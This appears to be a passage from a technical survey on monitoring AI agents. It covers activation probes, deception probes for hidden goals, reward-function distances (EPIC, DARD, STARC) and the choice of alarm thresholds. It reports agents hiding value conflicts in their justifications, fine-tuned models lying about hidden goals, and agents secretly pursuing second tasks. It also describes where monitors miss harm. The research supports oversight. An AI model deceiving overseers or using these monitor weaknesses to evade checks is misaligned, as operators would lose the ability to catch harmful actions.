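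The correlation between declared values and those expressed in the dilemmas was much weaker, at 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. An operator who relied on the questionnaire would learn little about what a model would recommend. But the dilemmas also measure answers rather than actions. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) argues that similar multiple-choice tests are poor at revealing gaps between values and actions in open conversation. The dilemmas also asked for advice, and a model may recommend the secure option to someone in debt because it is good advice, whatever the model's own priorities.

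In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) gave four web agents 14 tasks on imitation shopping, travel, restaurant and housing sites, with instructions that described a user's values or preferences. The agents usually followed these instructions, but discounts and advertisements often led them to choose against the user's values. The agents then wrote justifications that hid the conflict. A monitor that inferred an agent's values from its instructions or from the agent's explanation would have missed the conflict.

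### Probes that respond to the scene

A probe can also accurately detect something other than what the monitor needs to know. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested three ways of using a model's internals to warn of a harmful action before the model produces it. None became a reliable monitor.

For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, researchers used the direction in the activations that separates a fine-tuned version of the model from the original. It told the two versions apart perfectly (AUROC 1.000) but was useless as a warning. Its score stayed below the threshold in all 143 contexts the researchers checked just before the model's turn, and in all 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe answer they had begun for it.

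The researchers probed Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the end of such unsafe openings. Probes identified the prompt's subject area almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999, but the best probe for the model's later behaviour reached only 0.801. Its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than that of always predicting the more common outcome. Probes trained on one subject area and tested on another gave no improvement in five of the six combinations.

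The remaining test used a scenario in which Gemma 3 27B could resort to blackmail. Patterns in its activations corresponded sensibly to emotions. But when two versions of the scenario began with the same text, readings of these patterns were indistinguishable until the first difference, because identical input produces identical activations in the same model. The readings reflected the story so far, so an alarm based on them would have gone off in both versions or in neither. Steering the model with emotions also looked less significant when Fomin and colleagues compared it with steering towards unrelated concepts such as cats and weather.

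Deception probes can make the same mistake. In *Position* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Gupta, Nutter and colleagues found that two existing probes often flagged false statements that were not meant to deceive, including sarcasm, deliberately wrong answers in a game, an actor's lines and translations of someone else's lie. An office agent that translated a fraudster's emails for an auditor could repeatedly set off such a probe while doing what it should.

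*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues that deception probes detect intent. The choice of system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, whereas the training data explained 2.5%. This could be because the probes had learned to recognise an intention to deceive, whatever the topic, but the result fits equally well if they had learned to recognise instructions to be dishonest.

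### The same words from an honest and a dishonest model

Researchers can separate the scene from the intention by keeping the scene fixed and varying what the agent does. If two agents read the same threatening messages, and one archives them while the other destroys them, a useful probe should flag only the second agent. The agents must differ, for example in their training, or their activations will be the same.

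In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) ran a test like this with two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal. Training had given the goal to only one of them, so the same denial was a lie from one model and true from the other. A monitor that saw only the text could not have told the lie from the honest denial. Their probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

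The same researchers also trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, but to behave normally with users of the free version. When business customers asked about this goal, the model denied it, and the probe caught 94% of the denials. With free users the probe flagged only 2%, so an operator who tested the model only as a free user would have found almost no sign of the goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it is dealing with free users.

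Their probes, trained mostly on artificial conversations, also worked on tasks unlike that data. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which some agents secretly pursue a second task, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The advantage was clearer when the researchers allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless steps. On the largest Qwen model, the share of harmful steps that one probe caught was then at least 25 percentage points higher than the share caught by a text monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open-weight model. Probes also take far less compute to run.

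However, the researchers used these probes to check actions only after they had happened. After each tool call, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and the answer "No", then used the probe to check whether the model knew the answer was false. A gate would have to insert a question about a proposed action before running it, which the researchers did not try. The probe also detects lies, not bad values. If a user asks the office agent to delete the audit logs and it does so, "No" is a truthful answer. A false-alarm rate of 1% per step also means an average of about one false flag in a harmless run of 100 steps.

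### Controls, causes and new tasks

A probe can also score well by memorising which words go with which label, without having found a concept. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual control, which is to assign random labels to words and train the probe again. If the probe learns the random labels about as well, its accuracy on the real ones is poor evidence that the network represents the concept.

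Researchers also have to intervene, as Xu and colleagues did when they switched off the value neurons. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a similar test on a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones in Gemma 2 9B. The researchers split the model's activations into many features and found an overlap of only about 12% between the features that mattered most to the probe and those that mattered most to the model's output. Removing shared features changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

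A monitor doesn't always need to pass this test, since good predictions may be enough for an operator who only wants a warning. Gupta and colleagues point out that a feature can be useful for detection even if steering with it fails, much as a thermometer can reveal a fever without causing it. But claiming that the agent acts on the values the monitor reads requires evidence from an intervention. Without that evidence, the operator has less reason to expect the readings to keep predicting the agent's actions when the model or task changes.

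A probe's predictions also have to hold on tasks it was not trained on, and they should beat a guess based only on the subject of the prompt. More specific probes may help. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* proposes separate probes for 18 signs of misalignment instead of one for misalignment in general. Repeated readings may also help, since *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* reports that a probe's readings over the whole course of a model's reasoning distinguish the model's future behaviours better than a single reading. That fits what Okcu and colleagues found, since the agent could change its mind six times between a single early reading and its decision.

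## Measuring the distance between an agent's values and the standard

To flag a conflict between an agent's values and the standard, a monitor has to measure how large the conflict is. For the full server, the agent values the three plans at 10, 8 and 3, and under the standard they are worth 0, 9 and 6. The obvious approach is to subtract one list from the other, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. The result is the L2 distance:

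√((10 − 0)² + (8 − 9)² + (3 − 6)²) = √110 ≈ 10.5

This distance depends on the scale used for the agent's values. If the engineers had used a scale ten times as large for them, giving 100, 80 and 30, the agent would make the same choices, but its distance from the standard would be 125. An agent with the values 0, 90 and 60 would rank every pair of plans as the standard does, yet its distance would be 97, far greater than the original distance of the agent that favors deleting the logs.

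The L2 distance can also be small when the agent wants the opposite of what it should. If the standard's values were 0, 0.09 and 0.06, and the agent's were 0, −0.09 and −0.06, the two would rank every pair in opposite order, yet the distance between them would be only 0.22. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) raise both objections and look for a distance that depends only on which policies each reward function favours.

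### Changes that leave preferences alone

Such a distance has to ignore any change to a reward function that never affects a choice between policies. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is one example. Another is potential shaping, which engineers use to help an agent learn faster. They give every state s a potential Φ(s) and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a to

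R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

On the server, engineers might give the state "log folder open" a potential of 20 and every other state 0, with γ at 0.99. Opening the folder then adds 0.99 × 20 = 19.8 to the reward, and leaving it subtracts 20. If the agent leaves one step later, the discounted penalty is also 19.8, so the two cancel. A monitor that compared the rewards step by step would detect a large bonus for opening the log folder, although the bonus has no effect on what the agent prefers to do.

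Rewards that depend on chance can also change without affecting the behaviour of an agent that maximises its expected return, as long as their average stays the same. In the earlier search tree, asking the administrator was worth 6 if he replied that day and 0 if he didn't, with equal probability, so both numbers could be replaced with 3. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution. They build on a proof that two reward functions rank all policies in an environment identically if and only if they differ by some combination of scaling, shaping and S′-redistribution.

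### EPIC and DARD

Researchers used to evaluate a reward function mainly by training an agent on it and scoring the agent's behavior. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this can miss a bad preference. In their example, a user prefers A to B and B to C, while the agent prefers A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A in every test, as the user wants, but if A later becomes unavailable, it goes to C, which the user likes least.

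They proposed comparing the reward functions directly, with a distance called EPIC (short for equivalent-policy invariant comparison). The first step, canonicalisation, converts all shaped versions of a reward function to the same form:

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

Here S and S′ are states drawn at random, A is a random action and E is the average over them. A potential of 20 on the log folder lowers every reward for leaving the folder by 20. The average reward for leaving also falls by 20, so subtracting that average cancels the potential. The term for s′ does the same for the state the agent enters, and the last term removes any constant added to all the rewards.

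The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical reward functions over a sample of transitions and turns it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The EPIC distance, D, is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for exact opposites and about 0.71 for unrelated ones. In a small grid, Gleave and colleagues compared two reward functions that favour the same route if the robot always moves as intended, but different routes if it sometimes slips. The distance between the two functions was 0.27, even though watching a robot that never slipped would have revealed no difference.

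A small EPIC distance limits the agent's regret, which is how much worse its choice is, by the standard, than the best one. If G(π) is the return of policy π under the standard's rewards R, then

G(best policy for the standard) − G(best policy for the agent) ≤ 16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the overall size of the rewards and K measures how poorly the sampled transitions cover those that the two policies would use. With uniform sampling, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions, or 40,000 for 100 states and four actions. The bound proves that regret shrinks to nothing as the distance does, but it is too loose to tell an operator how much a distance of 0.1 might cost.

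EPIC's random states cause a problem when the reward function is itself learned from data. The formula needs rewards for moves between any two states, including impossible ones. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. No training data contains such a move, so the learned reward for it will be arbitrary. Their alternative, DARD (dynamics-aware reward distance), uses a world model to pick the states:

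C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S″) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S′,A,S″)]

In DARD, S′ is a state that could follow s, and S″ is one that could follow s′. In simulations of navigation and of a robotic arm, DARD was better than EPIC at predicting the performance of trained policies. But Skalse and colleagues note that DARD's last term can still include impossible moves, since nothing guarantees that S″ can follow S′. They construct an environment where two reward functions are 0 for everything the agent can do, yet the DARD distance between them is not 0. DARD also has no proven limit on regret.

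### STARC on the full server

STARC (standardised reward comparison) is a family of distances computed in three steps. The monitor canonicalises each reward function, normalises it and measures how far apart the results are:

d(R₁,R₂) = m( c(R₁)/n(c(R₁)), c(R₂)/n(c(R₂)) )

The function c has to remove both shaping and S′-redistribution, n is a measure of size, and m is a distance. (A reward function that is 0 everywhere after the first step stays as it is.) One choice for c, which Skalse and colleagues call value-adjusted levelling, or VAL, is

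c(R)(s,a,s′) = E[R(s,a,S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ is the state that follows action a, and V is the value function of some fixed policy, such as choosing at random. Averaging over S′ removes the redistribution, and the two V terms remove the shaping.

The calculation is short for the server because each plan counts as a single action with nothing after it. An agent that picked a plan at random would get 7 on average by its own values and 5 by the standard's. The monitor canonicalises by subtracting these averages, then normalises by dividing by the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squares.

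| | Plan A: delete | Plan B: archive | Plan C: ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's values | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Minus the average, 7 | 3 | 1 | −4 |
| Divided by √26 | 0.59 | 0.20 | −0.78 |
| Standard's values | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| Minus the average, 5 | −5 | 4 | 1 |
| Divided by √42 | −0.77 | 0.62 | 0.15 |

The L2 distance between the two normalised rows is about 1.71, on a scale from 0 to 2. The correlation between the agent's values and the standard's is −15/√(26 × 42), or about −0.45, which gives an EPIC-style distance of 0.85. This is half the L2 distance because the two formulas differ only by a factor of two on data like these.

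The plan the agent values most is worth 0 under the standard and the best plan is worth 9, so the agent's regret is 9. This is the largest possible regret, because the standard's values span a range of 9. Multiplying the agent's values by ten raises their average to 70 and changes the differences from it to 30, 10 and −40. The norm of these differences is also ten times larger, so the normalised row and the distance of 1.71 stay the same.

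A slightly better agent might value the plans at 7, 8 and 3. It would archive the logs, so its regret would be 0. But its correlation with the standard is exactly 0 and its STARC distance is 1.41, because it still prefers deleting the logs to asking the administrator. It would therefore delete them if the archive were full.

### What a small distance guarantees

STARC's advantage over the earlier distances is that Skalse and colleagues proved two things about it. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π under the standard, let "range" be the difference between the highest and lowest J that any policy can reach, and let d be the distance between the agent's rewards and the standard's. The first guarantee is that there is a constant U such that, whenever the agent likes policy π₂ at least as much as π₁,

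J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × range × d

When an agent switches to a policy it likes at least as much, it can lose only a limited share of what is at stake. That share shrinks as the distance between the agent's values and the standard shrinks, so a small distance is enough to keep regret low.

The other guarantee works in the opposite direction. There is also a positive constant L such that, for any two reward functions, some pair of policies exists where the agent likes π₂ at least as much as π₁ and

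J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≥ L × range × d

So a small distance is necessary for low worst-case regret, because when the distance is large, there is always some choice that the agent would get badly wrong. For the agent with values 7, 8 and 3, that choice is between deleting and asking, where it would lose 6 out of 9. Any two distances with both guarantees are within constant factors of each other, so Skalse and colleagues don't expect anyone to improve on STARC by much.

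EPIC has neither guarantee. Its regret bound depends on the overall size of the rewards, which can be huge even when the agent's choices make hardly any difference. It can also give a distance above 0 for two reward functions that rank all policies the same way. Gleave and colleagues had argued that no distance could bound regret from below in every environment, because in some environments no action matters and regret is always 0. STARC avoids this objection by measuring the distance for one particular environment, so the operator has to measure it again if the environment changes, for instance when the office agent gains permission to delete.

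An operator also needs the value of the constant U to turn a distance into a maximum loss. U depends on the environment and the chosen norms, and nobody is likely to know its value for a real server.

### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures on small random environments with 32 states and four actions. They generated 49,152 pairs of reward functions and calculated how closely each measure correlated with the regret from acting on one reward function when the other was correct. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with VAL and L2 norms. Squaring these correlations shows that EPIC and DARD each account for about 61% of the variation in regret and STARC for about 73%.

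Replacing the L2 norm with L1, which adds up absolute differences instead of squaring them, raised STARC's figure to 0.873. VAL did better than EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of 42 combinations of norm and distance, so its advantage doesn't depend on choosing a particular norm or distance.

The researchers could calculate every distance exactly in these small environments. For a larger test, they used Reacher, in which a simulated arm moves towards a target, and estimated the distances from samples.

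| Compared with the original reward | Expected distance | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| The same reward with potential shaping | 0 | 0.90 |
| A second, less valuable target added | Small | 1.26 |
| A random reward | About 1.41 | 1.38 |
| The negative of the original | 2 | 1.71 |

The sampled estimates rank the reward functions correctly, but their values are inaccurate. An equivalent reward function should have a distance of 0, but its estimate was 0.90. Skalse and colleagues think the error arises because the calculation adds absolute values, so random errors cannot cancel out. The estimate for the exact opposite, 1.71, happens to equal the exact distance for the office agent, which disagrees with the standard on only two of three pairs. An operator can use sampled distances to rank several agents, but shouldn't compare sampled distances with exact ones.

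The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still presents EPIC, DARD and STARC as the distances for evaluating reward models. It recommends them when the correct rewards are available for a dataset, because they don't require training a policy. A monitor has these rewards only if its standard already assigns a number to each outcome.

### What the sample leaves out

A sampled distance also depends on which situations are in the sample. Gleave and colleagues showed this with "Mirage", a reward function they designed to defeat their own method. In a maze with a goal behind a wall, Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one distant spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal. They measured EPIC distances using three sets of moves and trained agents on each reward function.

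| Reward function | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert's moves | Distance, mixture of both | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

An agent trained on the true reward scored −5.2. When distance was measured on random moves, Mirage came out closer to the true reward than a learned reward that trained agents almost perfectly. When it was measured on an expert's moves, which went straight to the goal, Mirage was indistinguishable from the true reward. Only the mixture of random and expert moves included enough samples near the distant spot to reveal the difference. An operator who measured the office agent's values only on situations from its normal working day would be repeating the test with the expert's moves.

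Canonicalisation can also fail to remove shaping when transitions are missing from the sample. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, note that a 10 by 10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but a robot that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. To test how missing transitions affect EPIC, they applied 1,000 random shapings to a reward function that gave every transition a reward of 1. EPIC should convert every shaped version to the same number, and it did when the sample included all transitions. The results had a standard deviation of 2.84 when about a third of the transitions were missing, and 7.36 when 77% were missing.

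Nyanhongo and colleagues' own distance, SRRD (sparsity resilient reward distance), adds more terms to the formula, chosen so that the transitions a sample is likely to contain are enough to cancel the shaping. In tests ranging from grids to the game StarCraft II, it was better than EPIC and DARD at recognising when two sets of rewards came from the same agent. They did not use STARC's approach because estimating value functions in a large environment can take as much computation as training a policy, which direct comparison was supposed to avoid.

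Even with a complete sample, all these distances can be small when the agent's values differ from the standard's on a rare catastrophe, because each distance adds up or averages many differences. For example, 1,000 outcomes on the server might have values from 0 to 10, with an average of about 5 and a standard deviation of about 3. The agent's values match the standard's exactly on every outcome except the loss of the audit records, which is worth 10 to the agent and 0 under the standard. The correlation is then 0.994 and the EPIC-style distance only 0.05, although the agent could destroy the records and lose the full 10 points under the standard.

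This does not break STARC's guarantee. The STARC distance here is about 0.11, so the constant U must be at least 9, and the worst possible result can occur at a distance that looks negligible. A monitor can also report the largest single disagreement, which here is the one over the audit records, but this should not replace the overall distance. When Skalse and colleagues based EPIC's normalisation and distance on the largest entry instead of the L2 norm, its correlation with regret fell from 0.778 to 0.052.

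Since an agent's preferences can shift while it works, a monitor may need to combine many estimates of them into one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies this for an agent that is still learning. If the distance is convex, meaning that the average of two estimates is never further from the truth than the two are on average, a series of estimates can be combined into one with an equally strong guarantee. The best-response distance isn't convex, and with it the guaranteed limit on the error is multiplied by the number of available actions. That would make the guarantee useless for an agent with hundreds of possible commands.

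### A short test instead of a distance

An operator may not need to know how far an agent is from the standard, only whether it is close enough. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare this to a driving test. They call an agent ε-aligned if, in every state s,

V*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε

where V*(s) is the best value anyone could achieve from s under the standard, and V(s) is what the agent's policy achieves. The office agent falls short by 9 when the server is full, so it passes only if ε is at least 9.

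To find a short set of questions, they assume that the standard and the agent both value outcomes by adding up weighted features, such as free disk space and lost records. For each state, the standard makes some action a best and some other action b worse. If w is the list of the agent's weights, the agent has to satisfy

w · (Φ(s,a) − Φ(s,b)) > 0

where Φ(s,a) is the discounted total of each feature that one can expect after taking action a and then following the standard's best policy. An agent that satisfies all these inequalities will never choose a policy that the standard ranks below the best. Many of the inequalities follow from others, so a program can discard most of them and use the rest as the test. They have to be strict, because an agent that valued everything at 0 would be acting consistently with its values whatever it did.

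For this server, a tester needs to check only whether the agent prefers archiving to deleting and archiving to asking. The agent with values 10, 8 and 3 fails because it prefers deleting to archiving. The one with values 7, 8 and 3 passes, which is the right result for this server, but the test doesn't check whether it prefers deleting to asking. Brown and colleagues suggest combining the inequalities from several environments when a tester wants the result to cover all of them. Including a server with a full archive would add the comparison between deleting and asking.

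Two questions were also enough in one of their own examples, where a robot crosses an island surrounded by water. The goal is worth 50, an ordinary cell −1 and a water cell −50. One question checks whether the robot prefers reaching the goal to wandering over ordinary cells, and the other whether it prefers crossing ordinary cells to crossing water. In a driving simulator, where the researchers derived the questions from a simulated person's preferences, one six-question test classified every agent correctly. When the preferences came from real people, a pilot test was right 72% of the time.

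The proof makes the strong assumptions that the agent acts consistently on a single reward function, that its values are built from the same features as the standard's, and that it answers truthfully. Language models fit the first assumption poorly, since their choices were often inconsistent in Ajayi and colleagues' tests. Exact certification is impossible if the tester can ask only what the agent would do, and not what it prefers, because an agent that chooses partly at random might answer correctly once and differently the next time.

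A tester who could build any environment, and see the agent's complete policy in it, would need only two tests to establish ε-alignment in every environment with the same states and the same standard. Nobody has that much control when testing a real agent, but the proof suggests that building a situation that reveals the agent's values can be more useful than asking many ordinary questions.

### Standards that no reward function can express

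All these methods need the standard to be a reward function, usually a Markov one, in which each reward depends only on the current step. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks. One of their examples has two states with two actions each, which makes four policies. Three are acceptable, and the one that takes the second action in both states is not. A reward function that makes the three acceptable policies equally good must make both actions equally good in each state, so the unacceptable policy is just as good.

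A rule for the server could let the agent delete the original logs or the backup, but not both. If each deletion carries no penalty, neither does deleting both. If each carries a penalty of 1, deleting both is correctly the worst choice, but deleting only one copy, which the rule allows, also carries a penalty. Engineers can avoid this by recording in the state which copies the agent has already deleted, though the number of states grows quickly with the number of such rules. For a small environment, Abel and colleagues provide efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward function or determine that none exists.

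Many ethical standards combine several objectives, which makes the limits stricter. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single Markov reward function can reproduce a ranking of policies by several objectives only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of those objectives. This excludes some familiar kinds of rule, except in trivial cases.

| Rule | How it ranks policies | Example |
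|---|---|---|
| LexMax | By the first objective, then by the next to break ties | Human safety before the robot's own |
| MaxMin | By whichever objective does worst | Help the worst-served person most |
| MaxSat | By how many objectives reach a threshold | Meet as many duties as possible |
| ConSat | By one objective, once another is high enough | Free the disk, provided the records are safe |

The ordered filter that Dennis and colleagues used in their robot is of the first kind. A large weight can't fully reproduce it. If keeping the records is worth 1,000 and each gigabyte of free space is worth 1, then a 1% chance of losing the records lowers the expected value by 10, and an agent would accept that risk to free 11 gigabytes. With a larger weight, the agent would still accept the risk, but only for more gigabytes.

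The proof concerns the ranking of all policies. If the engineers only need one fixed, deterministic policy to rank as the best, some reward function will achieve that. But agents in complicated environments rarely find the best policy, as Skalse and Abate point out, so the ranking of the imperfect ones matters. A monitor also needs this ranking to distinguish a clumsy plan from a disastrous one.

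Skalse and Abate show that Markov rewards also cannot, in general, express caution about risk. For example, someone might reasonably prefer a certain 5 to a coin flip between 11 and 0, even though the flip is worth 5.5 on average. STARC ignores such caution by design, because S′-redistribution treats a 1% chance of losing 100 as the same thing as a certain loss of 1. Markov rewards usually cannot express rules about what the agent could still do either, such as "always be able to return to the starting state". A standard that protects an administrator's ability to undo the agent's work is one such rule.

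An operator can still write a reward function that approximates the standard. The monitor will then measure the agent's distance from the approximation, which can be small even when the two share a fault.

### Distances for rules and divided opinion

The simplest measure for rules is the number of violations. Suppose the office has two rules, one to keep the audit records and one to stop the disk from filling up. Plan A, which deletes the logs, breaks the first rule. Plan C, which asks the administrator, breaks the second, and Plan B breaks neither. A and C have one violation each, so by this measure asking the administrator is as bad as deleting the logs.

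Keeping a separate count for each rule, in order of priority, avoids this. Plan A then scores (1, 0), Plan B (0, 0) and Plan C (0, 1). Comparing the first numbers before the second ranks the plans B, C, A, as the standard does. The monitor can then count the pairs of plans that the agent ranks in the opposite order, much as Mazeika and colleagues compared a model with their simulated assembly. This measure needs no reward function, and the monitor can leave out pairs that the rules don't rank. However, it gives a trivial reversal the same weight as a serious one.

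The measure a monitor uses can be asymmetric. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) chooses how to compare two reward functions based on the intended use, and accepts measures that aren't true distances. For example, an operator could count it as a worse error when an agent overrates a harmful plan than when it underrates a harmless one.

Where the standard is a spread of people's judgements, the monitor has to compare two distributions. With two possible answers, the gap Δ that Russo and colleagues used is enough. With more answers, the same idea becomes the total variation distance:

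TV = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|

where p(y) is the share of people who give answer y and q(y) is the share of the agent's repeated judgements that do. If half the people call a plan "acceptable" and half "unacceptable", an agent that always answers "acceptable" has a distance of 0.5. So does an agent that answers "acceptable" half the time and "doubtful" the other half, although it has come closer to registering the objection.

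The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, takes the order of the answers into account. It multiplies the share of judgements that would have to move by how far they would move. If "doubtful" is one step from either extreme, the agent that always approves has to move half its judgements two steps, a distance of 1. The agent that is sometimes doubtful has to move half its judgements one step, a distance of 0.5.

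Averaging people's scores first and then applying EPIC or STARC would hide how divided they are, just as a majority label does.

Small samples of people can also make an agent's values look further from public opinion than they are. The samples in Russo and colleagues' data average 32 people. If the public is evenly split, the share of objectors in a sample of that size will typically differ from the true share by about 7 percentage points, so an agent that matched public opinion perfectly would still have an average Δ of about 0.07.

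## From a warning to a decision

For a distance or a risk score to have any effect, an operator must choose a threshold, the score at which the monitor raises a flag, and a response, such as warning the agent or blocking the plan. If the threshold is too high, the monitor misses harm, and if it is too low, the monitor raises so many flags that people stop reading them.

### Most flags are wrong when harm is rare

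Suppose a company's agents submit 10,000 plans, and 10 of them would cause serious harm. The monitor flags 9 of those 10, so its recall is 90%. It also flags 2% of the 9,990 harmless plans, or about 200. Only 9 of its about 209 flags are correct, so its precision is about 4%.

Raising the threshold usually improves precision at the expense of recall. The numbers for the high threshold here are illustrative.

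| Threshold | Harmful plans flagged | Harmless plans flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 of 10 | 200 of 9,990 | 4% |
| High | 6 of 10 | 10 of 9,990 | 38% |

If b is the base rate (the share of plans that are harmful), R the recall and F the share of harmless plans that the monitor flags, then

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

With b at 0.001 and F at 2%, precision would be below 5% even with perfect recall. To make the flags more trustworthy, the operator has to reduce false alarms.

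Tests usually contain a much larger share of harmful plans than real work does, which raises the measured precision. If half the plans in a test were harmful, the monitor with the low threshold would have a precision of 98%. Safiron, the guard that Huang and colleagues trained on sabotaged plans, had a precision of about 91% when 40% of the plans were risky. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, its precision would be a little over 1% if only one plan in 1,000 were risky.

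*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out the same problem in its own results. Its detector had a precision of 0.97 to 0.99 on a test in which 144 of the 165 runs were failures. At realistic failure rates, most of its flags would be false alarms. The paper recommends choosing the threshold to give an acceptable false-alarm rate. An operator collects runs known to be harmless and sets the threshold so that the detector flags, say, 10% of them. This requires no examples of failure, which are hard to collect when failures are rare.

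Combined scores can also mislead. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can predict that a series of harmless-looking steps will end in an unethical act. It reports F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The benchmark pairs each unethical series with an ethical one, so a monitor that flagged everything would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. The smallest general-purpose model tested, Qwen3-0.6B, had an F1 of exactly 0.667 in all five subject areas when it answered without reasoning. Three specialised safety models scored between 0.175 and 0.261, worse than flagging everything. A larger general-purpose model, Gemma3-27B, scored 0.839, and human annotators scored 0.907 after the researchers excluded the weakest of them.

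### False alarms over a long task

A monitor that checks every step has many chances to be wrong. If it flags a harmless step with probability f, and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n steps is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, about 39% of harmless 50-step runs would contain at least one false alarm. The true share may be lower, because false alarms tend to cluster. An unusual but harmless task could set off the monitor repeatedly while ordinary tasks pass without a flag.

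Checking each flagged action a second time can reduce false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate that does this for the company's coding agent. A quick classifier first gives a yes-or-no verdict, leaning towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage examines that action with step-by-step reasoning.

On 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees, the first stage alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together flagged 0.4%. By the formula above, the first stage alone would interrupt about 99% of harmless 50-step runs, and the two stages together about 18%.

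The second stage also released some dangerous actions that the first had caught, which raised the share of missed dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. On the office server, this would be like treating "free some disk space" as permission to delete the audit logs.

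A flag in a harmful run may still be a false alarm. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested a guard with 847 pattern-matching rules on coding agents. The guard flagged 86% of the harmful runs, which would make it look effective if recall were the only measure, but more than three-quarters of its alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong. Of the harmful runs it flagged, only 23% had their first flag within three steps of the first harmful step. Flagging at random moments would have achieved 24%, and a detector that judged the meaning of the actions achieved 89%.

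### Weighing missed harm against false alarms

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose missing a harmful plan is L times as bad as a false alarm. In the example with 10,000 plans, the low threshold gives 200 false alarms and misses one harmful plan, so the total harm is 200 + L. The high threshold gives 10 false alarms and misses four harmful plans, so the total is 10 + 4L. The low threshold is better if L is above about 63. It could therefore be right to accept flags that are wrong 96% of the time when the alternative is permanently losing audit records.

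The same reasoning applies to a single plan. If the plan has a probability p of causing harm, flagging it is worthwhile when pL > 1 − p, which means

p > 1 / (1 + L)

If missing a harmful plan is 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the monitor should flag any plan with more than a 1% chance of causing harm.

This rule requires calibrated scores, meaning that about 30% of the plans scored 0.3 turn out to be harmful. Calibration is hard to check for rare harms, because an operator would need hundreds of plans with scores near 0.01 to tell whether about one in a hundred was harmful. SafePred's scores amount to yes-or-no verdicts rather than probabilities.

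A world model can also change its score when the danger has not changed. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* describes a simulated household agent that proposed pouring water into a mug next to a live power strip. The monitor blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulator did not allow it to switch off that object, so it proposed pouring again. This time the world model rated the hazard as manageable, with a risk of 0.45. That was below the threshold of 0.7, so the gate let the agent pour, and the benchmark recorded a safety failure.

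A false alarm can cost more than the time it takes to check, because the agent may abandon a good plan. Let g be the average improvement when a correct flag makes the agent reconsider, and d the average damage when a wrong flag does. Flags help on balance only if the monitor's precision exceeds

d / (g + d)

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) estimates this break-even precision for monitors that interrupt a model's reasoning and prompt it to doubt its last step. Llama 3.1 8B often abandoned correct reasoning when prompted by mistake, so the monitor's precision had to be at least 56% or 59%, depending on the type of prompt, for the prompts to help. With another model, prompts still helped when more than 70% of them were mistaken. An operator who replaces the agent's model may therefore need a new threshold, even with the same monitor.

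### Advising, revising, asking or blocking

The mildest response to a flag is to show the agent the forecast and let it decide. A false flag then does little harm, but an agent with bad values can ignore the warning.

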